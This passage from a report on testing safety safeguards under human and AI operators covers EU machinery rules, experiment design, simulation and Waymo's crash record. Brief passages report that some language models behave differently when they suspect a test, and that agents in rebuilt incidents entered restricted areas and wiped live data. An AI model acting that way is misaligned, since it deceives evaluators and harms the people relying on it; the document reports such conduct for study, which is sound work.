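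The objection therefore limits where monitors work but doesn't rule them out. Where distance, speed or force determines the danger, as in much of a factory, a monitor doesn't need learned perception. On a road, a monitor without it can also prevent many collisions, but obeying signs, signals and closures still depends largely on trained software.

### Europe's rules on "self-evolving" machines

European law also distinguishes trained software that performs a safety function from trained software that doesn't. Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system. These components and the machines containing such systems are two of only six categories that require third-party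 assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* reports that some industry associations asked for a delay, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed.

A trained camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand would probably need this assessment. A trained controller that only moves the workpieces, while an ordinary light curtain protects people, would not need it on that ground. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep trained components out of the safety function. This makes sense for the press, where the light curtain deals with the hazard, but it is less reassuring for a general-purpose robot, whose controller could put a soft toy on a hot stove without involving any safety component.

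The regulation's annexes don't define "self-evolving", but it seems to describe a machine that keeps learning after sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the term more broadly to include models that stopped learning before release, arguing that their unpredictability comes from training. Intertek has a commercial interest in a reading that requires more assessments, but its argument is sound because a network that stops learning before sale still has no complete specification or readable design.

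Manufacturers must make it possible to correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour at all times. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. For any machine, self-evolving or not, the log of safety software versions covers five years. The control system must block any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine generates while learning.

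The regulation also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. No one can guarantee this for a trained detector. However, when an objective cannot be met given the state of the art, the regulation requires manufacturers to come as close as they can. It sets no acceptable error rate, so manufacturers and assessors will have to work one out.

### Did machinery lose the protection of the AI Act?

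The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for high-risk systems. These rules apply directly to products in Section A of one of its annexes. Most of them don't apply directly to products in Section B, so lawmakers have to write equivalent rules into the law for each kind of product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

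Lawmakers did this because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and a manufacturer could have faced two sets of requirements for the same trained safety component. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than drop them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

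Trade unions objected. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called the result "a major regulatory gap". Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, set out the ETUC's case with the example of a forklift whose trained braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't add protections that the law lacks.

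The complaint about a gap until 2028 is weaker than it sounds, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028. Those rules wouldn't have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed in Section A. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's requirements, including outside assessment and the recording of safety decisions, take effect in January 2027. The forklift's manufacturer might then have to keep the missing record, but only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the workers' safety representative might never see it.

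The unions have a stronger argument about August 2028, when the AI Act's rules will start to apply to the products still in Section A. If the Commission is late, machinery will have no equivalent rules. It is also unclear what the Commission's requirements for machinery will cover. Ståhl and Romani note that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance and quality management. These matter for the forklift because its detector was trained on data to recognize people. The Commission could settle much of this by publishing its draft requirements well before the deadline.

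### Approving updates in advance

Approving a trained controller once isn't enough if its developer keeps retraining it. Salay and colleagues pointed out that training can produce a very different network even when the data hasn't changed, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A regulator could require a full review of every update, but that would delay fixes.

In 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve a plan for future changes to a device together with the device itself. The FDA issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Each plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without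 a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other changes follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new review.

Suppose a program marks possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner. The manufacturer would have to show that each new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one on every make of scanner, and to keep the old version ready in case of trouble. The plan wouldn't allow the manufacturer to use the program to look for tumours.

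A plan like this relies on testing the changed behaviour instead of trusting a design because it has not changed, which suits a network that nobody can read. But the tests need fresh data. If developers test many versions on the same scans and release the one that scores best, some of the measured improvement will be luck.

The approach is harder to apply to a robotaxi. A brain scan either shows bleeding or doesn't, and specialists can usually tell which, so the manufacturer can set a pass mark in advance. A change control plan would have caught the school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release only if its tests had included a car that had already stopped for a bus and might move off too soon. A regulator could require the developer to add each situation discovered this way to the tests for all later versions, and to release each version to a few cars first.

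Runtime monitors make updates easier to approve because the monitor doesn't have to change with the controller. The warehouse truck's developer could retrain the controller every week without changing the speed limit. The limit would need to be rechecked only if the truck's brakes or scanner changed, or if it had to carry a heavier load.

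## What experiments could show that a safeguard transfers?

Approving updates in advance depends on good tests, but most tests of AI systems measure the whole product with its safeguards switched on. They don't show how much of the safety comes from a particular safeguard, or whether that safeguard protected people better when a person was at the controls. The most direct way to find out is to have a person and then an AI system operate the same product near the same hazard, each with and without the safeguard.

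### The four conditions

Suppose that either a person or an AI system can drive a warehouse truck by remote control. Its safeguard is a buzzer that sounds at the controls when someone steps into the aisle. Experimenters push a foam dummy into the truck's path and count how often the truck hits it. For each operator, the buzzer's effectiveness is

*E* = 1 − *p*₁ / *p*₀

where *p*₀ is the share of trials that end in a collision without the buzzer and *p*₁ is the share with it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

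| Operator | Collisions without the buzzer | Collisions with the buzzer | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| AI system | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| More careful AI system | 2% | 1.6% | 20% |

The buzzer prevents three-quarters of the person's collisions but only a fifth of either AI system's, so it transfers poorly. An engineer needs all four conditions to see this. Without the human trials, the engineer couldn't rule out that the buzzer helps nobody. The trials that leave the buzzer out are needed too, because otherwise the engineer couldn't tell whether the AI system's collision rate of 16 percent, against the person's 5 percent, only means that the AI system drives worse.

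Whether the truck is safe enough depends on how many collisions remain, as well as on the buzzer's effectiveness. The more careful AI system makes poor use of the buzzer, yet it hits the dummy less often without a buzzer than the person does with one. If a reckless AI system's collision rate fell from 60 to 15 percent, the buzzer would transfer perfectly, but the truck would still hit the dummy three times as often as it does under the person. Even a rate of 1.6 percent is far too high if the truck meets people in the aisle every day. Experimenters should therefore report both effectiveness, which shows whether the old safeguard still works, and the remaining collision rate, which shows whether the product needs another one.

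### Has anyone run this experiment?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a safeguard in all four conditions. The closest is an experiment in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), in which a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The safeguard was a trained filter that predicted whether the arm's next movement would lead to a spill and replaced it with a safer one if so.

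The same filter worked with a person steering the arm by remote control and with two learned controllers. The weaker controller had learned from demonstrations with bags that were secretly sealed, so it had never seen its way of lifting cause a spill. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, an effectiveness of 64 percent. The better controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, too few to measure any effect. For the person, Nakamura and colleagues describe examples, such as the filter blocking a sharp upward pull, but give no spill rates. The experiment shows that one safeguard can serve both kinds of operator, but not whether it serves them equally well.

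Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, did test all four conditions, but with a nudge instead of a safeguard. Players chose between baskets of prizes and paid to see what was inside. In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. The offer raised average scores from about 161 to 175 points for people and from about 143 to 180 for GPT-4o Mini, a small model that newer ones have replaced. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), later agents chose a product about half the time when nothing was preselected and 86 to 92 percent of the time when it was the default. A safe default might therefore protect some AI operators better than it protects people, while an unsafe one would do more damage.

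The studies of manipulative websites exposed people and AI agents to the same hazard but didn't test a safeguard on both. Tang, Chen and colleagues compared people working alone with people supervising an agent, so only the agent had the safeguard of supervision.

### What should count as harm?

Several experiments have measured a safeguard under an AI operator only, and they show how much the result depends on what the experimenters count. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) reports tests of a trained driving system in 150 simulated scenes, with and without a separate emergency brake. The brake cut the average number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault from 34 to 11, or by 68 percent. But the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from about 15 to 24. The simulator doesn't count these collisions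 as the car's fault, but they would still hurt the people inside. If no scene appears in both counts, the total fell from 49 to 35, or by 29 percent. The researchers had also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may do less well on new ones.

A safeguard's measured effectiveness also depends on how experimenters define a collision. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield that keeps a robot arm away from moving objects. By the main measure, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of runs, an effectiveness of 58 percent. When only recorded contact between the robot and the object counted as a collision, the rate fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent, an effectiveness of 76 percent. Either definition is defensible, so experimenters should choose one before they see the results.

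A safeguard can also reduce harm by stopping the work. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard for computer-using agents cut unsafe completions from 37.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks, but agents safely completed 62.2 percent with or without it. The guard prevented a few harmful results without helping the agents find a safe way to finish.

An operator that can't do the job will also look safe. *SEAM* (2026) deals with this by pairing each dangerous task with a matching harmless one. All but one of the agents completed more than 90 percent of the harmless tasks, so lack of skill seldom explains why they avoided harm. The remaining agent completed only 60 percent, and its low rate of harm is partly due to lack of skill.

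### Making the comparison fair

The human and AI operators should face identical trials. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) shows how to do this with robots. Every combination of controller and safety filter had the same starting points, goals and person walking across the robot's path, with 100 trials per combination in each setting.

This is harder with people because they learn. Someone whose truck has just hit a dummy will watch for the next one. Each person should therefore do only a few trials, in random order, and between trials experimenters should clear any memory the AI system keeps. People may also take more risks with a foam dummy than with a colleague, so the measured human collision rate would be too high.

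The participants shouldn't know what the test is about. Guo and colleagues told their participants they were in a simulated shopping study. In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they had believed the manipulative designs came from the websites themselves. The participants were aged 18 to 37 and all shopped online every week, so their results may not hold for older or less experienced shoppers. A manufacturer has the same problem when it chooses between professional truck drivers and volunteers for the human trials.

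AI operators can also suspect a test, and some language models behave differently when they do. If a model is more careful throughout, its harm rates with and without the safeguard will both be too low. The problem is worse if the safeguard itself makes the model suspect a test, for example because the warning looks staged, since the model's extra caution then looks like the safeguard's effect. Realistic surroundings help, and so does comparing the model's behaviour in the trials with its behaviour in ordinary use. The model's written reasoning may reveal some suspicions, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

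The test software can disable a safeguard. One of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested often stopped to ask for confirmation. To keep the tasks moving, they had another language model answer and told it to say "yes" to requests for permission. That was reasonable for a study of manipulative designs, but in a test of confirmation prompts it would remove the person whose judgement makes the prompts useful.

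Tests of warnings also need a neutral message for comparison, because any interruption might make an operator pause and reconsider. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning that named the hazard with a neutral note of the same length. Only the warning prevented much harm, so the effect came from its content rather than from the interruption.

Safeguards that seem independent of the operator may also need testing with both human and AI operators. In track tests of two cars, *Will it stop?* (2026) found that failures of automatic emergency braking were associated with how much the driver's speed varied on the approach, but not significantly with the initial speed. The study calls for more tests to confirm this. If the link is real, an AI driver that holds a steady speed could get more protection from the same braking system than a person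 does.

### How many trials are enough?

If a product fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, that chance must be no more than 5 percent when *p* is 0.01:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The manufacturer needs 299 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470. Smaller tests show much less. Wang and colleagues calculate that an AI agent's true rate of harm could still be about 20 percent after 15 sessions without harm, and 11 percent after 30.

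Three hundred successes show that the remaining risk is below 1 percent, but not that the safeguard is the reason. To measure effectiveness, experimenters have to compare two rates, and the precision depends mostly on how many harmful trials they see. If *x*₀ of *n*₀ trials end in harm without the safeguard and *x*₁ of *n*₁ with it, the standard error of ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) is roughly

√(1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₀ − 1/*n*₀)

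With 100 trials in each condition of the invented buzzer experiment, the 95 percent range for the buzzer's effectiveness would be 36 to 90 percent for the person and −45 to 56 percent for the first AI system. A negative number means that the buzzer makes collisions more frequent. Together, these 400 trials would provide only modest evidence that the buzzer works better for the person. By the same formula, the 95 percent range for the 64 percent effectiveness that Nakamura and colleagues measured in 15 runs per condition is about 11 to 85 percent.

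The comparison needs more trials when the operator is safer. If the buzzer cuts the careful AI system's rate from 2 to 1.6 percent, experimenters would need about 17,000 trials in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. They could reduce that number by staging more dangerous situations, but the result might not apply to ordinary work.

### Why 300 runs may not be 300 trials

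The arithmetic assumes independent trials. If a controller always responds to the same scene in the same way, 300 runs of that scene provide no more information than one. Most AI systems vary somewhat from run to run, but the scenario can affect the results much more than this variation or even the choice of model.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. Across all the tests, five models from four companies repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions. The rates varied far more between incidents than between models. The models entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions in a copy of an incident involving a government health portal, and wiped live data in about half the sessions in a copy of the Replit database deletion. In 11 percent of the rebuilt incidents, the harm never recurred.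 Someone who ran only one of these scenarios could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how often the models make such mistakes.

Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent trials a set of repeated runs is worth:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. Suppose a manufacturer runs 10 scenarios 30 times each and *ρ* is 0.5. The 300 runs provide about as much information as 19 independent trials. If none of them fails, the manufacturer can claim a failure rate below about 15 percent, whereas 300 independent trials would support a claim of below 1 percent. Running 300 different scenarios once each would avoid the problem. The same correction applies to the human trials if 10 people do 30 trials each.

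The manufacturer can choose the scenarios by dividing the operational design domain into groups, for example by lighting, load and floor surface, and drawing at random from each. It should run extra trials in dangerous groups, but then weight the results by how common each group is in use. Suppose a truck hits the dummy in 1 percent of trials in lit aisles and 8 percent in dark ones, and one aisle in ten is dark. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 percent. An unweighted test with equal numbers of lit and dark aisles would give 4.5 percent.

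Accident records are a good source of rare scenarios. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses real crashes to generate simulated ones in which the other drivers react much as people do. However, these records mostly contain situations that people handle badly, and few would include anything like Waymo's school bus fault. Scenarios for AI operators should also come from AI incidents, and some should be hidden from developers so that nobody can train for them.

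### What can each method establish?

Few manufacturers will run the full experiment for every safeguard, so they have to combine cheaper methods.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario suite | Whether each version of a product handles a fixed list of situations | Situations that nobody listed |
| Simulation | How operators and safeguards compare in many scenarios, including some too dangerous to stage | The real rate of harm, unless physical trials confirm it |
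| Fault injection | Whether a safeguard responds in time to faults that testers cause on purpose | How often faults occur, and faults that nobody thought to cause |
| Observer study | Whether people nearby can tell what the product will do next | Whether they would react in time in real danger |
| Staged deployment | Harm in real use, including surprises | Rare harms, until the product has been in use for long enough |

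A suite of scenarios can work like a driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the driving software Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 scenarios in simulation. It took 1.02 seconds to react when merging into a roundabout and 1.31 seconds when meeting someone at a crossing, longer than 75 percent of human drivers. Existing data on people can provide this benchmark without new volunteers, but it only measures the driver. To measure a safeguard, testers have to run the suite again with the safeguard switched off.

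Shinde and colleagues recommend fault injection for testing a car's fallback and observer studies for testing its predictability. Observers are expensive, and a computer model of human behaviour might replace some of them. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) adjusted such a model to match human drivers in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third with the same settings. A model like this could help predict how people brake or swerve, but it would be little use for testing a new warning label because it does not simulate reading.

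A manufacturer can test a new safeguard by deploying it in stages. It could install the buzzer at a randomly chosen half of its warehouses, compare the two halves for a few months, and then equip the rest. This would test the buzzer around people in working warehouses. Injuries would probably be too rare to compare over such a short time, so the manufacturer would have to count near misses and assume that the buzzer affects both alike. It would be wrong to remove a safeguard already known to prevent serious injuries just to measure its effect, so tests without it have to use dummies or simulation.

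### How well does simulation predict reality?

Most of the evidence on simulators comes from robot arms and measures how often they complete a task, not how often they cause harm. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran the same five controllers on a low-cost arm and on a simulated copy of it. The simulator ranked the controllers in the same order as the real arm, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But it overstated every controller's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

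Other simulators underestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one controller stacked dishes in every real attempt but in only 34 percent of simulated ones, even though simulated and real results for that task had a correlation of 0.88 across the controllers. A high correlation means that controllers that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, but the two success rates can still be far apart.

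Agreement also varies with the task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks, which fell to 0.74 when the researchers included tasks that need precision. The robot placed glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 percent of real attempts but never in simulation. Good agreement in one setting also does not guarantee good agreement in another. The simulator SIMPLER did well in its original validation, but in a re-test cited by Hickok, its rankings agreed only weakly with those from new trials on real robots.

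Some of these errors would cancel out in a test of effectiveness, because effectiveness is a ratio. Suppose a safeguard really cuts the rate of harm from 20 to 5 percent, which makes it 75 percent effective. If a simulator doubles both rates to 40 and 10 percent, effectiveness is still 75 percent. If it adds 10 percentage points to each, the rates become 30 and 15 percent, and effectiveness appears to be only 50 percent.

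None of these studies checked whether a simulator predicts the effect of a safeguard. A simulator that ranks controllers correctly could still be wrong about an emergency brake if its tyres grip too well, or about a light curtain if it leaves out dust. A manufacturer can check by running a random selection of the simulated scenarios on the real product, with and without the safeguard. If the safeguard's effectiveness differs much between the simulator and the real product, the simulator may still be useful for finding problems, but its figures shouldn't go into a safety case.

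### When should an update trigger a new test?

A test result applies to a particular combination of operator, safeguard and surroundings. Changing the software around an AI model can matter as much as replacing the model, so either is a reason to test again. Hickok tested one language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the same 60 robot tasks with three ways of controlling the arm. The model completed 35 percent of the tasks when it commanded the arm directly, 67 percent when it wrote programs to control it, and 85 percent when it also left the grasping to a separate trained controller. These figures are success rates, but a change that large in what the robot does could easily change how often a safeguard has to act.

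A safeguard that doesn't suit the controller can cause harm. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested a trained filter meant to keep a robot's movements safe. When the filter kept adapting to the controller, the share of safe runs in one task rose from 57.8 to 80.2 percent. When the filter was trained beforehand and then left fixed, the share fell from 57.8 to 18.2 percent. Unsafe runs nearly doubled, which is an effectiveness of −94 percent. The researchers conclude that such a filter has to adapt to the current controller, so a manufacturer that updates the controller but keeps the old filter should not assume that the filter still helps.

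When to retest a safeguard depends on how it works. If it relies on the AI system to notice, understand or obey something, it needs retesting with every new version of the model. A fence beyond the robot's full reach needs retesting only if the robot gets a longer arm. A light curtain needs retesting if the machine becomes faster or carries heavier loads. The manufacturer should also retest before the product moves to new surroundings, such as from a warehouse to a shop, even if the product hasn't changed.

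Retesting software can be cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that running their rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, and the results show which mistakes have appeared or disappeared. Physical trials cost much more, so it makes sense to run scenario suites and simulations on every release and to repeat the physical trials when those results change or the update affects something the safeguard depends on. The tests with human operators seldom need repeating, because people change much more slowly than software. The manufacturer can compare each new AI version with the same human results as long as the product, safeguard and scenarios stay the same.

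## What does the safety record of driverless cars show?

Waymo's robotaxis drive millions of miles on public roads every week, and their crash record is probably the largest body of field evidence on any AI-operated product. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. By the same comparison, they had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 3 instead of 58.

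### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated vehicles. In 41 percent of the reported collisions that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. People seldom report such minor collisions to the police, so Waymo compares only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It counts every such crash in which something hit one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault.

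Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed cars rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate for crashed cars.

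Waymo also adjusts for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 percent of human injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82 percent lower than the adjusted human rate and 74 percent lower than the unadjusted one.

Waymo also allows for where its cars drive within each city. If *w*ᵢ is the share of its miles in area *i* and *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

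*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8, but a robotaxi fleet that splits its miles equally between the two areas should be compared with a human rate of 4. This adjustment helps explain why Waymo's advantage varies between cities. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix.

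The human mileage data are annual averages, so the main comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also doesn't adjust for the age of the cars. Newer cars have better safety equipment, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from the vehicle instead of its driver. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than people in latest-generation cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

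### Do other researchers find the same?

The latest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's own comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The June 2026 figures use the same methods and cover nearly five times that distance.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. To deal with the reporting problem, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, left the human figures unchanged and removed the minor crashes from the robotaxi figures. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After excluding incidents that weren't crashes on public roads under automated control, they judged that people would or might have reported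 only 22 percent of the rest.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The judgements were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

The two analyses agree less well on San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer crashes of all severities. They found 76 percent fewer injury crashes, while Waymo found 90 percent fewer. Their benchmark for human drivers in the area is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap. Most of it probably arises because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense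 streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark fits its cars' routes better, but the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either benchmark.

Both analyses compare Waymo's cars with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than these drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so their crash rate is unknown.

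### Why deaths are harder to judge

In the United States, deaths are several hundred times rarer per mile than the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether developers could prove by test driving that their cars were as safe as people. The calculation is the same as for trials without a failure, with miles in place of trials. If human drivers cause *h* deaths per mile, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence is

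*n* = ln 20 / *h* ≈ 3 / *h*

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which it puts at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

The US traffic death rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. At the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was about a million miles short of that, a distance it covers in less than a week. The agency's rate for the first quarter of 2026 is lower, at 0.99, and would raise the required distance to 303 million miles.

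However, the calculation assumes that nobody has died, and each death increases the distance required. That distance also depends on the rate chosen for human drivers. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer match. In Waymo's cities, away from freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate partly because it counts every driver in a crash, as Waymo's figures do.

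| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at the national rate (millions) | Miles needed at the local rate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 136 |
| 1 | 431 | 215 |
| 2 | 572 | 286 |
| 3 | 705 | 352 |

The table uses the national death rate and assumes one death per fatal crash. At the local rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. It reports three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, provided it obtained all the police reports. The fatal crash rate of Waymo's cars is significantly below the human rate if at most one of the three was fatal, but the difference could still be due to chance if two or three were.

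Even the local rate may make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars did most of their driving on slow roads, where crashes are less often fatal, their expected number of fatal crashes would be lower than six.

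It takes much longer to prove a modest improvement than to rule out a worse record. If the true death rate is a fraction *s* below the human one, the distance needed to show any improvement with 95 percent confidence is roughly

*n* = 1.645² × (1 − *s*) / (*s*²*h*)

For a 20 percent improvement, the formula gives about 4.9 billion miles, close to RAND's figure of 5 billion. For a 50 percent improvement, it gives about 490 million miles, but only about three deaths would be expected over that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warns that the normal distribution behind such formulas is inaccurate for so few crashes.

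The fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same things, such as speeding and drunk driving, cause both. The cars could still have a rare fault that seldom causes minor injuries but kills when it occurs.

### What can a good average hide?

Waymo's advantage varies a great deal with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
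|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers do, but the reduction is much larger for other types of crash. The robotaxi is probably the car in front in most cases. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, other drivers ran into a Waymo car 13 times and a Waymo car ran into another vehicle twice. Waymo cars were hit at a rate 40 percent below the human rate, but with so few crashes, the true rates could be the same. Robotaxis may be hit because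 they brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it, but the crash counts can't confirm this.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. The comparison doesn't require mileage figures, but it can't show whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent.

The comparison leaves out some harms. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause a death without hitting anything. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which two other cars collide while avoiding a robotaxi that stopped suddenly, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that were not hit. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses and into closed lanes, the incidents that caused no injuries did not affect the injury rate, however dangerous they were. The comparison also excludes freeways, where many of the lane closures were.

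Average risk can also fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose human drivers in a town injure 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would injure 5 occupants and 15 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 80 percent, but pedestrian injuries would rise by half. In Waymo's figures, however, injury crashes fell by more than 80 percent for each of three groups: pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues found no improvement for cyclists, but their estimate is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from a large decrease to a large increase.

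Driverless cars could also shift risk from some districts to others. Koopman (2025) notes in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents involving San Francisco's fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district with high drug use. Two serious Cruise crashes happened at the district's edge. In one, a robotaxi collided with a fire engine, and in the other, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

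Eleven of 74 incidents is 15 percent, a lot for one small district. But this doesn't establish that robotaxis are more dangerous there than elsewhere. A district with many emergency calls and heavy robotaxi traffic would have many incidents even if the risk on each trip were the same everywhere. To tell whether the risk differs, researchers would need to know how many robotaxi miles and fire calls each district has. Waymo publishes where its cars drive within each city, so researchers can at least find the district mileage for its fleet. For someone waiting for an ambulance in the Tenderloin, though, the number of incidents matters more than the rate per mile.

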